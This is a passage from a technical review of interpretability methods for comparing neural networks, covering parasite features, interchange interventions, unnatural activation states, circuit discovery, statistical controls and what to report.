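*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general false pass. A parasite feature links a direction that separates inputs by some property to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The unused copy of y in the adding network works in much the same way, but in a parasite feature neither direction has to be unused or silent.

The first example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule: a verb should be singular after a masculine subject ("The man next to the counter is") and plural after a feminine one ("The woman next to the counter are"). No competent model follows this rule. Suppose someone adds a neuron to an ordinary English model that records the subject's gender but has no connections to later layers, so the model behaves exactly as before. A map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls verb number, so that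 swapping the combined value makes gender appear to control the verb. Real models often don't need the added neuron, because their activations already separate subjects by gender.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can produce a perfect pass for a yes-or-no property if the following conditions hold:

- Moving an activation far enough along the steering direction, one way or the other, decides which of two outputs the network gives.
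- The two kinds of input lie on opposite sides of zero along the separating direction, with some margin.
- Inputs of the same kind lie close together along the separating direction, compared with how far they are from the points where the output is no longer certain.
- The steering and separating directions are not parallel.

The third condition matters because the map has to amplify differences along the separating direction. Suppose inputs of different kinds differ by at least 2 along it, and an activation may have to move by as much as 4 along the steering direction to change the output. The map must then amplify differences by more than 2. But it will also amplify differences between inputs of the same kind, and these must stay too small to change the output. If those inputs differ by at most 0.5, and an activation can move by 1.5 without changing the output, any amplification between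 2 and 3 will work. None of the conditions requires the network itself to connect the two directions.

The paper also proves a version for rotations under stricter conditions, but most of its experimental results use slightly more flexible maps. These maps rotate the whole activation, apply a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swap one of those two. The linear step lets the map read along one direction and write along another.

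Sutter and colleagues used these maps to test the absurd rule on pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters that handles both gender and number correctly. Swaps at the subject strongly shifted the odds towards the verb form the rule predicted. Rotations also had some effect, but a weaker one that was less consistent across layers. This false pass would be easy to catch, because pythia-1b does not follow the rule on ordinary sentences.

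The second experiment is more worrying because other researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm it tests. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The algorithm proposed to explain this adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a separate variable to record whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly richer maps succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

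To see how the swap worked, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional subspace and plotted the change in the output. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by ten along the other. Whether a sum had a carry therefore did not predict where its activation lay along the direction that changed the answer. The plot for the absurd rule had the same pattern. For comparison, they also plotted ordinary subject-verb number agreement, where singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

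Removing the subspace for the carry lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. If all pairs of ones digits are equally likely, 45% of sums have a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model needed the carry signal in that subspace. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components could have made up for the loss, and that the model may still represent the carry elsewhere or nonlinearly. The result discredits this alignment but doesn't show that the model has no carry variable.

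In another experiment, the same kind of map could also use the presence of a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten. No sensible addition algorithm does this, so success at changing the answer by ten is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in that way.

A map learned jointly for two networks could make the same kind of link between them. Suppose two language models both make verbs agree in number, and both have activations that separate subjects by gender. A map could read gender from the first model and write it along the direction that steers verb number in the second. Swaps within each model could also pass, because each model has both a direction that separates gender and one that steers verb number. A researcher might then report that the models share a variable through which gender controls verb number, when neither has one. If the training used only swaps from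 the first model to the second, the first would need only the gender direction and the second only the verb-number direction.

No one seems to have tried this. MAS normally uses scaled rotations, which make such links harder to find, and the experiments on parasite features give little indication of how often rotations would find them.

### Swaps that put a network into unnatural states

A swap combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the result may be an activation that no ordinary input produces. Suppose all the natural activations for some class lie within a circle of radius r centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that if natural activations fill almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates, some swap of coordinates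 will produce a point outside that shape. They also found unnatural activations in published uses of three common intervention methods, including DAS.

Unnatural states can be harmless. In the copying network, replacing h₃ alone gives the state (1, 0, 5), which never occurs naturally because h₁ and h₃ are always equal without intervention. Since h₁ has no effect on the output, the unnatural state does not weaken the conclusion that h₃ carries x.

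An unnatural state can activate a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, where the network answers "A" if any unit is active. On natural inputs, the first or second unit is active for class A, no unit is active for class B, and the third unit is never active. They take an activation from class B and add the average difference between the classes. Only the third unit becomes active, and the network answers "A". This answer comes from a unit that plays no part in the network's ordinary decisions, even though the result looks like evidence of how the network represents class A. In an extended version of the example, the same change appears safe in some contexts but produces a third answer, "C", in others.

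The extra loss from MAS can reduce the problem by keeping swapped activations close to natural ones. When Grant and colleagues added this loss with a small weight to DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the swapped activations became more natural and IIA did not fall. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they trained one map only on this loss and another only on the network's outputs. Both maps had an IIA above 99%, but the distance between swapped and natural activations was 0.007 for the first and 0.032 for the second. Maps trained with this loss also worked better on classes left out of their training.

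They caution that staying closer to natural activations does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It may also do little against parasite features, because a steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. In the second adding network with its extra copy, the swap for x + y produced the state (7, 5, 2), which is also the state for the input (7, 2, 3). If all the inputs are digits, 67% of swaps lead to a state that some input also produces.

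Similar responses to unnatural states are poor evidence that two networks share an algorithm, because each network might produce the predicted answer through units it never uses on ordinary inputs. Swapping values between networks adds to the risk of unnatural states, because it combines values from one network with the rest of the activation from the other. A researcher could therefore measure how natural the combined activation is in each direction of exchange, and check whether any normally silent units have become active.

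### Several algorithms that fit one network

Passing the test for one algorithm does not rule out others, even when no swap is obviously misleading. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests in the same network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces.

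Some of this variety is harmless because the algorithms may differ only in level of detail. The variety is a problem when the algorithms give conflicting accounts of what the network computes. The second adding network with its extra copy passes the test for x + y through the copy and the test for y + z through its second slot, but it uses only one of these sums.

Suppose one network is compatible with algorithms P and Q, and another with Q and R. A researcher who tests only Q will conclude that they match, while one who tests only P will conclude that they differ. Testing both networks against several rival algorithms shows more of the algorithms each is compatible with. For example, the first adding network fails for y + z, so testing that sum would distinguish it from the second. But if the first network also kept an unused copy of y, both networks would pass for both sums, and the test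 would no longer distinguish them.

Finding only one alignment would not prove that the networks share computation either. Sutter and colleagues point out that a unique alignment can still be parasitic.

### Checks that can expose a false pass

The main defences can be compared on the second adding network, which has an unused copy of y, because the right answer is known there. The table shows how the false alignment for x + y would fare under each.

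| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Allow only rotations | No exact pass, but a close one if the copy is ten times larger |
| Try numbers larger than those used in training | Still passes |
| Look for unnatural states after a swap | 33% of swaps produce one |
| Remove the third slot | Ordinary answers stay right |
| Fill the base's third slot from a random input, then swap | Correct on only 10% of trials |
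| Plot the output over the first and third slots | Output changes only with the first slot, but x + y changes with both |

Restricting the map is the simplest defence, and it excludes the lookup tables on which the theorem about unrestricted maps relies. However, researchers may then miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that there is no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complex map with a higher one. Researchers can still use the untrained-network control from the original DAS experiments.

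Held-out inputs are useful only if they differ in kind from the training inputs. Names absent from training exposed the flexible maps for indirect objects, but new pairs of familiar names did not. Even inputs that differ in kind can fail to expose a flexible map. Testing the adding network on larger numbers doesn't help, because the copy of y is present whatever their size.

Removing the subspace exposed the problem with the carry, but that result must also be interpreted carefully. In the adding network, removing the first and third slots together would ruin the answer, because the network needs x. The researcher would have to remove them separately to discover that only one matters. Filling the third slot with a value from another input is a more direct test. It leaves ordinary answers unchanged but breaks the swap, which could not happen if the first slot held x + y. Sun and Toneva's Congruity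 similarly alters the parts of a network that should not matter.

Plotting the output over the subspace is the most informative of these checks because it shows whether the direction that distinguishes inputs is also the one that changes the output. It is practical only for subspaces of two or perhaps three dimensions. To compare two networks, a researcher would need to plot both, since a genuine variable in one could match a parasite feature in the other.

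### Whether generalisation should decide

Geiger and colleagues return to the two equality circuits to offer a more general way to choose between alignments. In the second circuit, where B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, a researcher can intervene on B₁ by changing D₁ and D₂ together. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0. Setting D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1 changes B₁ to 0 and keeps B₂ at 0. The answer becomes 1, as it would in the first circuit.

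The second circuit does implement the first if interventions can be chosen freely enough. Geiger and colleagues accept both this and the theorem about unrestricted maps, because such an alignment does let someone control the network's output in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such alignment explains the network's behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation predicts what a system will do beyond the cases already examined. Suppose a child has learned to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has a general variable for whether the second pair matches, it should still work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the variable was narrower than the researcher thought. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether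 language models would succeed on new versions of a task. They expect the best restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and task.

With two networks, this suggests learning the maps on one type of input and using them to predict both networks' answers on another, including their mistakes. If the networks share a general variable, the same maps should still work for both. This test would rule out the maps that depended on familiar names, and probably many others that rely on accidental features of the training inputs.

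It would not eliminate the false alignment in the adding network as long as the copy of y remains. Someone who cares only about predicting the effects of swaps might have no reason to reject that alignment. But Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how further training will change a system. Since no answer depends on the copy, training could erase it without affecting the network's accuracy. The alignment for x + y would then fail, even though the network still added y and z first.

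## What the tests cost and how to combine them

Each check against a false pass adds work, and the tests have different prerequisites. In the table, counterfactual labels are the outputs a stated algorithm predicts after a swap. Read access means the researcher can record activations, and write access means the researcher can overwrite them.

| Test | Stated algorithm | Labels or targets | Access | Trained maps | Human analysis |
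|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | No | None, or correct answers | Outputs only | None | Choosing varied inputs |
| Stitching | No | Correct answers, or the receiver's outputs or activations | Read one or both, write receiver | One per direction | Little |
| Interchange interventions with DAS | Yes | Counterfactual labels | Read and write, each network | One per network | Proposing the algorithm |
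| MAS, everything relevant | No | Sender's outputs | Read and write, both | One per network | Little |
| MAS, named variable | Yes | Counterfactual labels | Read and write, both | One per network | Proposing the algorithm |
| Cross-model patching | No | None, or matching inputs to fit a map | Read one or both, write receiver | None for closely related models, otherwise one per direction | Choosing sites and inputs |
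| Circuit comparison | No | Pairs of inputs with different answers | Read and write, both | None | Interpreting each part |
| Congruity | No | None | Read and write, both | Linear fits between altered versions | Choosing what to alter |

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that many comparisons of outputs need only black-box access. Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface is therefore limited to the first row. A researcher who can only read a network's activations can train Grant's maps on them, but testing whether the maps work requires intervening on the network.

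### Counting the maps

A stitch carries activations in one direction between one pair of networks, so n networks need n(n − 1) stitches at each site. Four networks need 12 stitches at one site, or 36 across three sites. MAS needs one map for each network at each site, so the same four networks and three sites need 12 maps.

Grant presents this as a saving in computation, but he tested MAS on only two networks at a time and notes that fitting more at once could produce worse maps. Fitting the four networks pair by pair would require two maps for each of the six pairs at each of the three sites, or 36 again. If all four can share one set of maps, there are fewer maps to learn but not fewer swaps to run, because MAS trains on swaps in every direction, including those within each network. That makes 16 directions per site and 48 altogether, compared with 36 for stitching.

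These counts assume that the researcher knows which sites correspond. Pairing every site in each sender with every site in each receiver would take 108 stitches. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) notes that when researchers train stitches individually, each pass through the network can update only one stitch.

The computation is modest for small networks. Grant passed 10,000 training swaps through his counting networks 1,000 times, using a single graphics card. Each swap takes far more computation in a large language model, because training has to run the layers after the site both forwards and backwards.

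Searching for a site can take more compute than fitting any single map. Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS partly to avoid a brute-force search through groups of neurons, which is slow and can miss the best alignment. But researchers using DAS still have to choose a site and a subspace size. A 12-layer model reading ten tokens has 120 combinations of layer and token, and trying four subspace sizes at each would mean training 480 rotations for one variable.

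### Finding an algorithm to test

The greater difficulty is coming up with an algorithm to test. Proposing one is easy for adding three digits but much harder for summarising a document. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that searching a network for a stated algorithm cannot find one that nobody specified in advance.

Researchers can work in the other direction by finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find a circuit. In one version of the problem, the circuit must have at most a given size and, by itself, give the same output as the whole network on one input. They prove that this version is NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every network,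 and most computer scientists believe none exists. Trying every subset of neurons soon becomes impossible, because a network with 30 neurons has about a billion subsets and one with 300 has about 10⁹⁰.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls into a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a candidate could mean searching all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the problem remains hard even for shallow networks and that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

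These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, which form the MLP part of a transformer, with each neuron treated as a separate unit. Trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They say their results should not stop attempts to interpret networks, because solving easier versions of the problem can still be useful.

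In one of these versions, the researcher looks for a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes that output. Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit and prove that it can be found efficiently. The researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, which must happen if the output with no neurons is wrong. The circuit just before the change qualifies, though it may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

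Common search methods probably find circuits of this kind. Removing neurons in a different order can lead the search to a different circuit in the same network. So if a researcher finds different circuits in two networks, the difference may come only from where each search stopped.

Faster methods estimate which connections matter without testing every subset. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that the computation required by its method, CircuitLasso, grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined. Whether CircuitLasso requires less computation than a method based on interventions therefore depends on how many locations the researcher includes.

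### An order of work

It makes sense to run the less demanding tests first, since they can make some of the more demanding ones unnecessary. When to stop testing depends on the claim being made.

1. **Compare outputs on varied inputs.** The researcher should compare individual answers as well as accuracy, since two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. Stop here if the claim is only that the networks behave alike on these inputs. If they often disagree, they do not follow the same complete algorithm, though they may still share some of its variables.
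2. **Stitch in both directions.** Success is enough for a claim that each network can use the other's activations for the task, or for building a hybrid.
3. **State the variables.** The researcher writes down the algorithm and at least one rival, preferably before seeing any swaps. This step supports no claim by itself.
4. **Test each network separately.** If both pass, the researcher can say that both behave as the algorithm predicts under the tested swaps. If each network passes for a different algorithm and fails for the other's at every plausible site, the researcher can stop and report a difference at this level of detail.
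5. **Exchange the variables.** Success supports the further claim that the networks store them in compatible formats. This matters to someone who wants to move a probe or a steering direction between them, but two networks can share an algorithm without it.
6. **Ablate.** The researcher removes or randomises parts of each network to find out whether its ordinary answers depend on the matched subspace, and whether the swaps depend on parts that the network does not use. A claim that both networks use the variable needs this step, which can overturn a pass at step 4 or 5.
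7. **Test new types of input without retraining the maps.** A claim that the networks share a general algorithm, beyond the examples used to find it, has to wait for this result.

A failed stitch at step 2 should not end the testing, because the training method may have caused the failure. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined two large image models with 24 layers each. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, and SigLIP 2 from images paired with text. When they cut the models after layer 2 and trained the stitch only to classify satellite images, the hybrid scored 25.1%. They then trained a new stitch in two stages, first to reproduce SigLIP 2's last-layer activations and then to classify the images. This hybrid scored 51.7%, with both models' weights unchanged.

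Mai and colleagues suggest that the first method worked poorly because the training signal had to pass back through all the frozen layers after the cut to reach the stitch. This fits their result at layer 22, where the same change of method raised accuracy only from 68.6% to 71.8%. Matching activations at the cut also had a weakness, because small errors there could grow in the later layers. Their stitches were small nonlinear networks, so the better scores are weaker evidence of similarity than scores from a linear stitch would be.

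### Controls for every test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

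A researcher who tries three sites and four subspace sizes runs twelve tests. If each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one false pass would be 46%. The researcher should therefore train the maps on one set of input pairs, choose the site and size on a second, and compute the final score on a third.

The same six controls apply, with small changes, to most of the tests.

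| Control | Procedure | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exchange | Write a network's own activation back, then swap values between two of its own runs | Damage from the procedure, or a site where the swap cannot work |
| Second training seed | Repeat with networks that differ only in their random starting point | Treating ordinary variation between training runs as a meaningful difference |
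| Untrained network | Repeat with random weights | Maps that can produce the result by themselves |
| Shuffled sources | Keep the expected answers, but take the replacement values from other sources | Success that does not depend on the source's value |
| Wrong variable | Train maps for a variable that the networks should not use | Maps that can make almost any variable appear to work |
| Random subspace | Swap the same number of randomly chosen dimensions | Effects that any swap of that size would have |

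Self-exchange controls can be used with both patching and stitching. The write-back control in the Pythia experiment is an example for patching. For stitching, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of stitch into each model alone to test whether their hybrids scored well only because the stitch added trainable weights. The hybrids still scored higher than the single models with the added stitch.

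Grant's experiment with toxic and nontoxic language models shows why a second seed matters. Activations transferred more successfully between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one, which suggests that the method had detected toxicity. But he found no significant difference between pairs of nontoxic models and mixed pairs. He needed several models of each kind to discover that the effect was one-sided.

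*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists more specific versions of the untrained-network control, such as randomising only one block or using checkpoints from partway through training. If an alignment works equally well before and after the network learns the task, it is unlikely to explain how the network does the task.

The wrong variable should be as easy to decode from the activations as the right one, or the control will be too easy to pass. The gender rule that Sutter and colleagues tested is a good example, and their plots and ablations are useful whenever a wrong variable passes.

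The results of all the tests also depend on how training begins. Athanasiadis and colleagues used the same procedure to initialize their ordinary stitches and the ones they trained on synthetic images, and averaged their results over three random starts, because a difference between the two methods could otherwise have come from different starting points.

### Reading a mixed result

Suppose two networks have learned to add three digits, and a researcher tests them for the variable x + y. IIA is 0.95 within network 1 and 0.93 within network 2. The researcher then uses MAS to exchange x + y between the networks, and the score in the worse direction is either 0.90 or 0.45. Each score comes from 400 independent pairs of inputs held out from training.

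IIA has the sampling error of any proportion. If p is the score and n the number of pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.90 and n = 400, the standard error is 0.015 and the interval is about ±0.03. For p = 0.45 and the same n, the interval is about ±0.05.

The formula works only if the pairs are independent. Combining 20 base inputs with 20 source inputs also gives 400 pairs, but if success depended almost entirely on the base input, the researcher would have only about 20 independent observations, and the interval at 0.90 would be ±0.13. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs, which Grant includes by calculating his error bars over pairs of separately trained networks.

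A score of 0.90 is close to the most the researcher could expect. Grant treats the score within a single network as an upper limit for the exchange. The lower of the two networks' scores here is 0.93. If the researcher used separate pairs for the two tests, the difference of 0.03 has an interval of about ±0.04, so it could be due to chance. A swap that did nothing would score about 0.07, the share of pairs in which the base and source have the same x + y. If the controls also give the expected results, the researcher can conclude that both networks have a value that acts like x + y at these sites, in formats that a scaled rotation can match.

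A score of 0.45 is too far below 0.93 to be sampling error, and too far above 0.07 to mean that nothing was transferred. Both networks have just passed the test for x + y on their own, so the score does not establish that they use different algorithms, and the researcher has to consider several explanations.

The maps may be poor. A score of 0.99 on the training pairs, for example, would suggest that the maps had overfitted and needed more data. The researcher can also test the training procedure on a match that must exist, by copying network 1, applying a random rotation to the copy's activations at the site, and changing the copy's next layer to undo the rotation. The copy still performs the same computation, so if MAS can't exchange x + y between it and network 1 with a score near 0.95, the training procedure is at fault.

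The sites may not correspond, because network 2 might still store x and y separately at the chosen layer, with a different direction for each digit. Swapping both digits together would work within network 2, but it would be hard to turn a single sum from network 1 into two digits with a rotation. The researcher can check for this by swapping x alone in network 2, then repeating the exchange between networks at a later layer. A score of 0.90 at the later layer would mean that the original test compared a sum in network 1 with two digits that network 2 had not yet added.

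The networks may use different codes for the same variable. For example, one may space the sums evenly and the other unevenly, and no scaled rotation can match the two. The exchange might then work for small sums and fail for large ones. The researcher can replace the direct exchange with a lookup table that lists, for each of the 19 possible sums, the average value that network 2's matched subspace takes. The researcher identifies the sum that network 1 holds and writes the corresponding value into network 2's subspace. If this raises the score to about 0.90, the networks probably differ in how they encode the sum. However, this result adds little to the two separate tests, because the table translates between the codes, which would be unnecessary if the networks shared a format.

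Evidence that the networks use different algorithms has to come mainly from the tests of each network. Network 2 might add y and z first and pass the test for x + y only through an unused copy of y. The researcher can check for this by filling the copy from a random input. If network 2 does add y and z first, it should also pass the test for y + z. If network 1 fails that test but still passes the one for x + y under the same kind of check, the researcher has good reason to say that the networks add in different orders.

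The same problem can occur with the score of 0.90, because a false alignment can also be exchanged between networks. The researcher should therefore run these checks after a success as well as a failure.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of error that correspond fairly well to these cases. A poor map is an estimation error, and a code that no rotation can match is a problem with the kinds of explanation allowed. The third kind occurs when several algorithms fit equally well, so the data do not determine which one is right. The fourth is measuring one thing and claiming another, such as finding compatible codes and claiming a shared algorithm. More input pairs help mainly with estimation.

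### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers declare what they are trying to explain, report the remaining error with its uncertainty, and compare the result with explicit alternatives such as randomised networks. For a comparison of two networks, readers need at least the following details:

- the networks, including how many training seeds of each the researcher tested, and how often their answers agree without intervention
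- the algorithm, its variables, and any rivals the researcher tested
- the types of input, how the researcher paired them, and the share of pairs in which the swap should change the answer
- every site and subspace size the researcher tried, and how they chose the final ones
- the kind of map, its training objective and starting point, and the amount of training data
- the score in each direction and within each network, with the number of independent pairs and an interval
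- the result of each control, including any that failed
- the inputs on which the swaps failed in each network, and the scores on new types of input

The meaning of an IIA score can depend on the share of pairs in which the answer should change, which is easy to leave out. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. If the answer should stay the same in 80% of pairs, an accurate network will score about 0.80 even when the swap does nothing. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for the pairs in which the answer should change.
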